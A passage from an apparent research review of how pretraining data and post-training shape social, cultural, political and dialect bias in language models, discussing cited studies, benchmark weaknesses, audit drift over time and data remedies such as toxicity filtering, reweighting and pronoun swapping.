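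The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. But most responses were generic. Items that the model produced for at least half the cultures, such as chicken or jeans, made up 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses, while memorised items made up about 4% and 1%.

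The model also sometimes attributed items from cultures with a lot of text to other cultures. For example, it described Koreans wearing Japanese kimonos. The more documents a culture had, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures (a correlation of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). This fits the idea that a model relies on what it learned about larger groups when it has few examples of a smaller one.

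Nigeria was among the five countries with the most memorised foods, so a count by country would give little cause for concern about the midwife's readers in Kano. But the method treats Nigeria as one culture, and most of those foods could come from the south. Comparing countries is also a problem because those with more web text differ in other ways, and may, for instance, have more distinctive dishes that foreigners write about. Li and colleagues could not change the number of documents about a culture and see what happened.

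The strongest correlation comes from models that handle both images and text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in the images of LAION-400M. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the images whose captions contained the word, leaving out images that showed both sexes.

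They compared these shares with bias in two kinds of model. For CLIP, which matches images to text, they measured whether each word fitted pictures of women or men more closely. They also asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of each kind of person and counted the women. A straight line fitted to the dataset's shares explained 57–71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test images, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's.

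The 60–70% figure measures how well the dataset predicts which words lean male or female, not what share of the bias the data cause. A model that exactly doubled every imbalance would get 100%, even though half of its bias would be amplification. The unexplained part may still come from the data, through indirect links between words or errors in the labels. The versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the labelled dataset only approximated their real training data.

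Girrbach and colleagues found large racial skews in the dataset. People whom the software labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in images with crime-related captions as in the dataset overall. It is unknown whether the models absorbed such skews in proportion, because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

### Comparing data recipes

If the corpus shapes the bias, changing the corpus should change it. Yahia and colleagues tested this on DataDecide, a set of models with the same design and the same training budget of 100 billion tokens but different data recipes. Each row below compares a model trained on an altered corpus with one trained on the original, and gives the change in bias score in percentage points:

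| Original corpus | Alteration | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | Reddit removed | +0.12 | −0.57 |
| Dolma 1.7 | FLAN, a set of instructions and answers, removed | −0.89 | +0.43 |
| Falcon+CC | Top 10% by a DCLM-style quality classifier | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10% by a DCLM-style quality classifier | −1.85 | +1.00 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | −3.75 | −1.62 |
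| DCLM-Baseline | Top 3% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | −7.15 | −1.95 |

Removing Reddit hardly changed the overall scores, but the scores for individual types of bias moved in different directions. The gender score moved towards 50% on both benchmarks, while the race score went up on one and down on the other. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. On CrowS-Pairs, the same style of quality filter raised bias for one corpus and lowered it for another. A developer could easily remove a source that looks offensive and find that some biases had grown.

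Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each recipe in this comparison had only one model, trained with one seed. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, all trained on the same corpus, overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, and StereoSet scores from 56.6% to 59.5%. The standard deviations were about 1.2 and 0.8 points, compared with 1.8 and 1.1 across the 25 recipes. If seeds matter as much for the DataDecide models, they could account for about half the variance that seems to come from the recipes.

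By that standard, the fall of 1.85 points is well within the range of chance, and the rise of 3.70 points is borderline. The same doubt applies to mixtures of corpora. A blend of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus alone (61.9% and 61.0%), but the choice of random seed could explain the difference.

The fall of 7.15 points is too large to dismiss in this way. It also fits a pattern, since the stricter selection for educational text had the larger effect. Such text may contain fewer stereotypes, or a model trained mostly on textbook prose may be worse at predicting the informal sentences in CrowS-Pairs, which would also move its score towards 50%. The result still calls for caution, because the change on StereoSet was much smaller and a model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself scored an unremarkable 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs.

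### Training models further on partisan text

A data recipe changes many things about a corpus at once. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test of political slant. They continued training copies of RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word, on six collections of text of similar size. The collections came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets and from corresponding parts of Reddit. The researchers removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, so they were testing ordinary partisan writing.

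The political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, gave each model a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. Training on left-wing text generally moved the models to the left, and training on right-wing text moved them to the right. In the most striking case, left-wing Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

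The researchers also trained copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. All the copies started from the same checkpoint and learned the task from the same examples, so any systematic difference should come from the partisan text:

| Further training | Hate against Black people | Hate against LGBTQ+ people | Hate against white people | Hate against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
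| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that models trained on left-wing text were slightly better at detecting hate against minorities. Those trained on right-wing text tended to do better on hate against white people and men, but the one trained on right-wing Reddit was the worst of the four models on hate against men. When detecting misinformation, models were stricter with outlets from the opposing political side. The gaps are mostly one or two points, which would still affect many posts on a large platform.

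This is the best evidence here that a slant in text causes a slant in a model. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a current chatbot, because the models are small and old, and the partisan text came at the end of their training instead of being mixed in from the start. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the political compass test complain of vague statements, an unclear scoring method and a libertarian tilt, and that its questions reflect Western debates. Left-wing and right-wing outlets also cover different subjects, so the text differed in more than opinion.

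Comparable experiments on social stereotypes are rarer. Yahia and colleagues mention that Pythia's developers studied how the frequency of gendered words in the corpus affects a model, but that work covered only gender.

### Looking inside the model after post-training

Post-training barely changed the overall bias score of OLMo 2 1B, but the same score could in principle come from different internal workings. Yahia and colleagues used a technique called activation patching to investigate. They applied it to StereoSet pairs about gender, race and profession, in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. For a pair such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", it works as follows:

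1. Run the model normally and save its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Italy". This weakens the preference for "lazy".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation and see how much of the preference returns.

The share that returns is

(restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

where each term is the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in that run. Putting back the activation for the group's name at the first layer restored between 58% and 82% of the lost preference, depending on the model and the type of bias.

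The researchers then swapped activations between the finished model and its version from before post-training. At that position, the swapped activations worked about as well as the model's own, with differences of at most 2.4 percentage points. Post-training therefore seems to have left the representation of the stereotype in place. In six of the nine combinations of model and bias type, the change in the strength of the preference was too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three (gender and profession in OLMo, and profession in Qwen), post-training strengthened the preference by 8–14%.

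This result is to be expected, because post-training had changed these models' parameters very little and an activation at the first layer is still close to the raw representation of the word, so the two versions should be interchangeable there. The test also compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences, so it does not measure how the assistant behaves in conversation, where a chatbot can retain an association internally but rarely express it.

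### Faults in the benchmarks

Much of this evidence depends on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which have well-known weaknesses. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined both, along with two similar benchmarks. It found that the benchmarks' makers often had not said clearly what they wanted to measure, and that many items were ambiguous or relied on unstated assumptions. One StereoSet pair, for example, contrasts an Asian chess player with a Hispanic one. A model could prefer the sentence about the Asian player because many leading players come from India and China, and the benchmark would count this as bias. Yahia and colleagues used a version of CrowS-Pairs with some of the original sentences corrected, but they had no such revision of StereoSet.

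Part of the score may also have nothing to do with the group. In the patching experiment, adding noise to the group's name should have removed most of a preference that depends on the group, but for gender in OLMo 2 1B it removed only about 40%. Either the noise left the name partly recognisable, or the model finds many of the stereotyped endings more likely whichever group the sentence mentions. The proportion removed varied a lot, reaching about 85% for race in Qwen2.5.

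Results for individual categories are fragile because some categories are small. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance and 65 about disability, so a single pair changes the score by about 1.5 points. Removing any of the tested sources from Dolma raised bias about physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and about religion on StereoSet, but the religion category has only 79 pairs, and the physical appearance score was among those that varied most between seeds.

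Bias tests that use questions instead of ready-made sentences don't suit small models. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. OLMo 2 1B and 7B tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that does this can get a bias score near zero even if it is biased on the other benchmarks.

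Larger models can answer such questions, but their corpora are mostly closed, which limits all research of this kind. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters. The early rise in bias appeared at every size tested, so it is plausible in larger models trained similarly, though the leading companies' training mixtures may be very different.

### Is bias only a data problem?

Even a perfect corpus would not guarantee an unbiased model. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argues that design choices can add to the harm caused by bias in the dataset. For example, Hooker notes that the length of training can affect accuracy for groups with little data. Another such choice is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model. This protects individuals, but it can also prevent the model from learning what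 is distinctive about a small group, since only a few examples carry that information.

Hooker also doubts that developers can fix data well enough. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises the argument, they would have to know in advance which characteristics will lead to harm, and have complete and reliable labels for them throughout the dataset. Such labels are especially unrealistic for a web corpus, because most pages contain no information about who wrote them. Even with the labels, a model can infer a characteristic from something else, such as a person's likely ethnicity from their name or postcode. Changing the model's design may therefore be less work than collecting comprehensive data.

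The ten Pythia models had the same corpus and design, yet their scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. So the corpus does not determine every bias, and Hooker is right that a model is more than a reflection of its data. But that gap amounts to 14 of the 72 pairs, and some of them may be near-ties that a tiny change could reverse. All ten models followed much the same path during training, and their overall scores ended up within four points of one another. This suggests that the corpus and the shared design set the general level of bias, while chance affects the details.

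Nobody can predict how a seed will affect bias, so it isn't a design choice in Hooker's sense either. The seed that came closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the one that came closest on StereoSet, and the models' rankings kept changing during training. Developers therefore can't reduce bias by picking a good seed. To compare corpora, they can train several models with different seeds on each one and trust a difference between corpora only if it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds. This is expensive for large models but feasible for small ones.

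## What post-training changes in a chatbot

Post-training uses much smaller sets of text and ratings than pretraining, but these sets have their own biases. They can add to a bias from the pretraining corpus, reduce it, or make the model less likely to express it openly.

### How example answers and ratings shape an assistant

Developers usually begin post-training with example answers, which the model learns to predict token by token, as it did the corpus. OLMo 7B, for instance, learned from 2.46 trillion tokens in pretraining and then from Tulu 2, a collection of roughly 350,000 examples. If such examples nearly always describe engineers as men, the model learns that an assistant describes engineers as men.

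Next come preference ratings. People can't compare all the answers that the model writes during training, so the developer often trains a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose two answers say the same thing, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and raters pick the standard one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores the standard answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

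The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training reached its theoretical optimum, then for any two answers to the same request

new odds = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a common choice, a model that used to write both answers equally often would now write the standard one about 58 times as often. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong habit in the assistant. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the assistant on the ratings without a separate reward model and has the same optimum.

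The raters' preferences therefore matter a lot, but Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) note in *Rejected Dialects* that outsiders know little about who the raters are. Sometimes the rater is another language model, which also brings in biases from that model's training.

### Gender and occupation, from corpus to assistant

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, measured what these stages did to OLMo 7B. For each of 220 occupations, they took a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma, the model's corpus, and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then had three versions of the model write over three million texts about people in these jobs. Their main score is the distance between the share of women and an even split, so 0.35 corresponds to a split of 85 to 15:

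| | All occupations (average) | Computing and mathematics | Construction | Healthcare support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Base model | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| After example answers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| After preference ratings | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The base model exaggerated the corpus's shortage of women. Training on example answers reduced the average imbalance. After training on preference ratings, the average imbalance was 0.25, which matched the corpus's, but the model now over-represented women in most occupations. The ranking of jobs still followed the old stereotype, with manual work gaining the fewest women.

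The post-training data only partly explain this. In Tulu 2, 61% of the gendered mentions near occupations were male, so it was more balanced than Dolma but did not favour women. In the preference data, men outnumbered women in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was smaller in the accepted ones (12.8% against 20.4%). Preference training pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, so it may have moved the model further towards women than either set of answers.

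The comparison between versions is imperfect because the base model completed unfinished statements, while the other two answered questions. Thaler and colleagues also discarded every text with no gendered words or with words for both sexes. If an assistant mostly writes "they", the scores cover only its remaining answers.

### Exchanging the finetuning data

Testing a model before and after post-training shows what changed, but not whether the final model's biases come mainly from the pretraining corpus or from the new data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two sources by swapping finetuning data between models. The original finetuning data was Tulu 2 for OLMo-7B and Flan, a collection of tasks, for Google's T5-11B. The researchers finetuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured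 32 biases in the twelve resulting models. Most were cognitive biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer, but the list also included stereotyping.

Models finetuned from the same pretrained model had more similar patterns of bias than models finetuned on the same data. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by finetuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The order was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned.

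This suggests that pretraining matters more, though 0.104 is a low score and leaves most of the variation unexplained. The main experiment also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and may therefore preserve more of the original model. T5 and OLMo differ in design as well as in corpus, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining data may come from the design. The experiment exchanged only example answers, not preference ratings.

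Testing only the base models would have missed some of these biases. One test measured whether the believability of a conclusion affects how a model judges a valid argument. Both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), but after their original finetuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the exchange, most of the models still scored in the direction typical of their pretrained model. Finetuning seems to have brought out tendencies that the base models already had but this test could not detect.

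### Direct questions and dialect cues

Post-training can also hide a bias from the most obvious test, asking the assistant about a group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners rate speakers after hearing recordings in different dialects. They gave language models tweets in African American English or standard American English, using prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". One set of tweets paired 2,019 in African American English with standard American English translations, and another contained unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

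The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4, and also asked them directly about African Americans. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it only quoted text in the dialect. The associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded from people since 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain these associations.

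The dialect also affected decisions. In an invented trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They sentenced a defendant who had committed murder to death rather than life in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. No court would decide a case this way, but an employer might well use a language model to screen applicants' writing.

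To see what human feedback had done, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They used people's ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt quotes the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small improvement for the dialect is not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues argue that filters and raters remove open racism because people recognise it, while the common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This is plausible, but the comparison used nine prompts and could easily miss a modest improvement. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways besides human feedback.

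Later studies support the general finding, though they mostly test it in other ways. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (May 2026) reused the paired tweets with a finer rating scale and reports a stronger bias when a model sees both versions together than when it rates them separately. A tool that ranks job applicants against each other may therefore be more biased than a test of single applications would suggest.

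*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini still produced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in extremely positive language. A check that scored only the sentiment of the answers would have missed the stereotypes.

Newer models still work less well for people who write in the dialect. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models the same reasoning problems in both dialects and found lower accuracy on the African American English versions in every family tested, including GPT-5.5. In nine smaller models, the dialect reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, more than random typing errors or translation into another language did. These results measure competence and don't show that the models produce the same stereotypes as in 2024. The conviction and death-sentence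 rates come from models no newer than a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so they can't be treated as figures for current chatbots.

### Reward models that mark down dialect

Reward models may be one reason human feedback doesn't remove dialect bias. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. After they used software rules to translate the texts into African American English, every model picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. For example, one model correctly favoured refusing a standard English request for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN when the request left out "is" and the possessive ending.

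All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the same answers translated into the dialect, even when the request was in the dialect. But this may be because the translations sounded odd. Students who spoke the dialect had rated similar ones only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models gave higher scores to standard English, nine gave higher scores to the dialect, and two showed no significant difference. This test isn't ideal either, because the texts came without requests, and a reward model normally scores answers to requests.

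Yang tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems with the same correct answer in both dialects. Eight had a significant average preference, but its direction varied with the subject. On average, they scored standard English higher for problems about algorithms and the dialect higher for logic and planning, and all the effects were small. When Yang presented single words without context, words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones. Testing only a word list would therefore give the wrong impression of how these models score whole texts.

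The evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American English is thus stronger than the evidence that they consistently score it lower than standard English. It is also unclear whether an assistant should answer in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

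### Why some tests show less bias and others do not

The largest audit so far found that instruction tuning, which is training on requests and answers, reduces bias. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models. They wrote sentences that settle the right answer whatever name appears in them. If a sentence says that a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners checked them, for instance, the country is not credible, whether it is Sweden or Algeria. They then inserted the names of countries, companies and 984 politicians and calculated, for each name and sentence,

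δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the model's score for the sentence with that name, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for the same sentence across all the names. A name's bias is its average δ. Sweden's bias was +0.62 and North Korea's was −1.26, and left-wing politicians scored higher than right-wing ones.

The average size of the bias was 0.432 in base models and 0.346 in instruction-tuned models, a reduction the paper describes as very small (0.086 standard deviations). The paper gives the same two figures for the variation between languages, so one pair may be a mistake. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones, at 0.105 against 0.076. In both comparisons, the models favoured and penalised the same kinds of names.

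This is compatible with the finding by Yahia and colleagues that post-training barely changed a model's bias score. The score records only which sentence of a pair is more probable. If post-training reduces the ratio of the two probabilities from 4:1 to 2:1, the stereotyped sentence is still more probable and the score stays the same, although a measure of the ratio would show a large improvement.

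The overall share of women can also rise while the differences between jobs persist. Suppose a base model portrays 5% of carpenters and 60% of nurses as women, and post-training raises these figures to 35% and 90%. Women are no longer scarce overall, but the gap between the two jobs is still 55 points. Thaler and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo, where the overall share of women changed far more than the ranking of jobs by share of women.

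The entity audit's measure can also miss changes in the size of a bias. It divides by the spread of each model's scores, so it mainly captures how consistently a name does better or worse from sentence to sentence. If post-training halved every difference between names, s − μ and σ would both halve and the result would not change. Larger models may score as more biased partly because they respond to names more consistently.

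The result also depends on whether the test names the group. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had less bias when the prompt named African Americans and more when it only quoted African American English. Post-training can therefore reduce bias on one test and preserve it on another in the same model, so a claim about its effect is not much use without a description of the test.

### Testing an assistant, and testing it again

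Anyone checking an assistant for bias should test it indirectly as well as asking it about groups. For a health chatbot in northern Nigeria, a checker could ask what it thinks of Hausa speakers, then send it the same question about bleeding in pregnancy in textbook English and in the mixture of Hausa and English that the midwife's readers use. Comparing the two answers would show whether some readers get worse advice. People who write in that mixture should prepare the questions, since a clumsy translation can itself change the answers.

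Such a test needs about 800 independent texts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 62.1% and 68.7%. Pairing texts that have the same meaning in both dialects usually reduces that number.

The results can also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests in total. Models from five companies decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much, based on descriptions that varied only in the founder's name and university. One model, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name after a year, and Facchini sent it identical prompts. Its overall pattern of nine effects had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage of attending an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. But no single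 change passed the strictest statistical test, and the 2025 records don't confirm which model answered.

The direction of the main bias was much more stable. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, across every company's models. But the size and form of the bias varied. When DeepSeek replaced its model, the gap between the two groups' funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts given to funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. Auditors who measured only those amounts would have reported a big improvement.

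By November 2026, two of the four models from the first audit had been retired, a third was no longer available on the service Facchini had used to access it, and GPT-4.1 was due to shut down in January 2027. Companies promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. Google now sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model. It announced this in a changelog but does not indicate it in the model's answers.

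Checkers should therefore use a dated version of a model where one exists, and save the exact prompts and any version information returned with each answer. They should repeat the test whenever the company announces a replacement, redirection or retirement, and also at regular intervals, because some changes are unannounced. Running the test twice within the first few weeks also helps show how much the results normally vary. When Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities had barely changed (0.37 to 0.38), but Claude Fable 5.1's had risen from 0.71 to 0.88. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether Claude had changed or normally varies that much.

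## Choosing a remedy: remove, reweight, add, rewrite or correct later

A developer who finds a harmful skew in the corpus can remove text, give some of it more weight, add new text, rewrite existing text, or leave the corpus alone and correct the model afterwards. Each remedy has side effects, and pretraining a large model again to undo a bad choice is very expensive.

### Removing text

To remove abusive text, a developer scores every page for toxicity and drops those above a threshold. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured what this does to a model. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, and used the Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1, to decide what to drop. The table compares each model with one trained on all of C4, in a version without the word blocklist:

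| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse at recognising toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. On its hardest round, the model's score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Strict filtering is therefore a poor choice for a content moderation model, and Longpre and colleagues suggest removing some of the least toxic text instead.

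The weaker question answering was probably not just due to having less text, because removing the least toxic 8% improved it. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of one or two percent may be chance.

C4's word blocklist reduced toxic output by 25.6% and removed 21.4% of the text. The classifier with a threshold of 0.7 did nearly as well and removed only 14.2%. Dropping whole sources was less efficient. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2% but made question answering 2.7% worse. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2%.

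In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used the same API to choose which pages to remove and to judge the models' output, so the results could partly reflect the API's own mistakes. They also asked people to rate the output. Their strictest filter kept 22% of C4's documents. When the resulting model continued a harmless prompt 25 times, the chance of at least one toxic continuation, according to the API, was 17%, compared with 44% for the unfiltered model. The human raters agreed that filtering had reduced toxicity.

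But after strong filtering, they judged most of the continuations that still scored high to be harmless. In the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". At that point, further filtering with the same scorer would probably remove more harmless text than abuse.

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The increase was larger for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English, and larger for text about female actors than about male actors. Among ethnic groups, it was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. A developer who checks only the average loss would miss these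 differences.

A biased scorer does similar damage when a developer uses it after pretraining. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to a pretrained GPT-2. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times with another method at its strongest setting.

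Xu and colleagues blame biased labels on the comments that all four methods learned from. Developers should therefore test a scorer on each dialect before using it at any stage.

Removal seems to work better for specific knowledge than for abusive language. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats left models ignorant of the subject even after someone tampered with them. In other researchers' experiments, the effects of filtering toxic text were less durable. The paper hypothesizes that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. By the same reasoning, removal should work fairly well for a false claim planted by a known network of sites, but badly for a stereotype that appears on millions of ordinary pages.

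### Giving scarce text more weight

A developer can give a language or community more influence by repeating its text. If a language has T tokens of usable text and gets a share h of a training run of D tokens, the model reads each of its texts

r = hD / T

times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a study from Apple with more than 2,000 training runs, found that developers can reuse scarce text 15–20 times if they mix it with plenty of other text. With too many repetitions, the model gets worse at predicting new text in the language. The best number depends on the amount of text, the model's size and the computing budget.

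Suppose there are 1 billion tokens of usable Hausa. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, repeating them 20 times would raise Hausa's share to 2%. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, the same repetition would raise it to only 0.2%, and reaching 2% would take 200 repetitions. As training runs grow, the share of scarce languages therefore shrinks unless someone finds more text. Repetition also adds no new writers, so twenty copies of the midwife's answers are still one person's advice, and any mistake in them appears twenty times.

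Text in a larger language can partly make up for the shortage. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) tested this on models with 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters and a limited amount of Arabic. Adding English improved the models more than searching for better training settings did. English can probably help a model with reasoning and general knowledge, but not with what only Arabic speakers write about. It may also make the model more likely to fill gaps with English-speaking habits, similar to how OLMo-7B wrote about Koreans wearing Japanese kimonos.

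Adding languages can also make a model worse at the ones it already knows, because they all share the same parameters. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) found that making the model larger reduces this problem, though well-resourced languages gain the most. An enlarged model lost less of its English ability when it was trained on several new languages at once than when it was trained on more English first. The problem may be smaller than developers fear, since *Pythia* (2023) reports that the multilingual model BLOOM did worse than other models on three English tests but not on five others.

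### Adding new text

The easiest new text to obtain is often in pages the developer has already rejected, and a better filter might recover some of it. Recovered pages may not be enough. African American English, for example, would have been scarce in C4 even without the blocklist. In such cases, someone has to collect text that crawlers miss, such as clinics' PDF leaflets or transcripts of local radio, with the owners' permission. Collecting it is slow, but it is the only remedy that adds information the corpus never had.

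Adding text is also a natural response to a one-sided account of a dispute. The earlier experiment with partisan news and Reddit posts suggests this could work, but most of the shifts were small. A developer who adds a small amount of independent journalism to trillions of tokens may see no effect. It would then make sense to limit how much text any one publisher or government supplies on the subject.

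### Swapping gendered words

To weaken a stereotype without losing text, software can exchange "he" and "she", "man" and "woman", and so on in some of the documents. If "she" makes up a share a of the pronouns near "nurse" and the software swaps a random share s of the documents, the new share is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

With a = 0.8, swapping a third of the documents lowers the share of "she" to 60%, and swapping half lowers it to 50%. But a balanced corpus may not produce a balanced model. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, treats this as an open problem. A developer who has decided what share of women an image generator should show for each job cannot yet calculate what share the training data should have.

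Pythia's developers showed that changing pronouns in the training data can affect a model even late in pretraining. Starting from saved checkpoints, they repeated the last 7% of training for four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same text in the same order, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones using software. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried this over the last 21%.

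The WinoBias test measures which of two people in a sentence, such as a developer or a designer, a model takes a pronoun to refer to. The preference for stereotyped answers fell in every model, and the largest came to prefer answers that contradicted the stereotype. Gender bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, and the models became only slightly worse at predicting text.

Because little else changed, this is strong evidence that the pronouns caused the difference. A developer building a finished product would swap pronouns in both directions and in only some documents, because a model that reads only feminine pronouns at the end of training will overcorrect.

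In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more selective test on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They identified the professions on which a model showed bias and swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned those professions. They changed masculine pronouns to feminine for professions stereotyped as male, and did the reverse for those stereotyped as female. They then repeated a short stretch of early pretraining three times with the altered text and compared the results with repeats on the original text.

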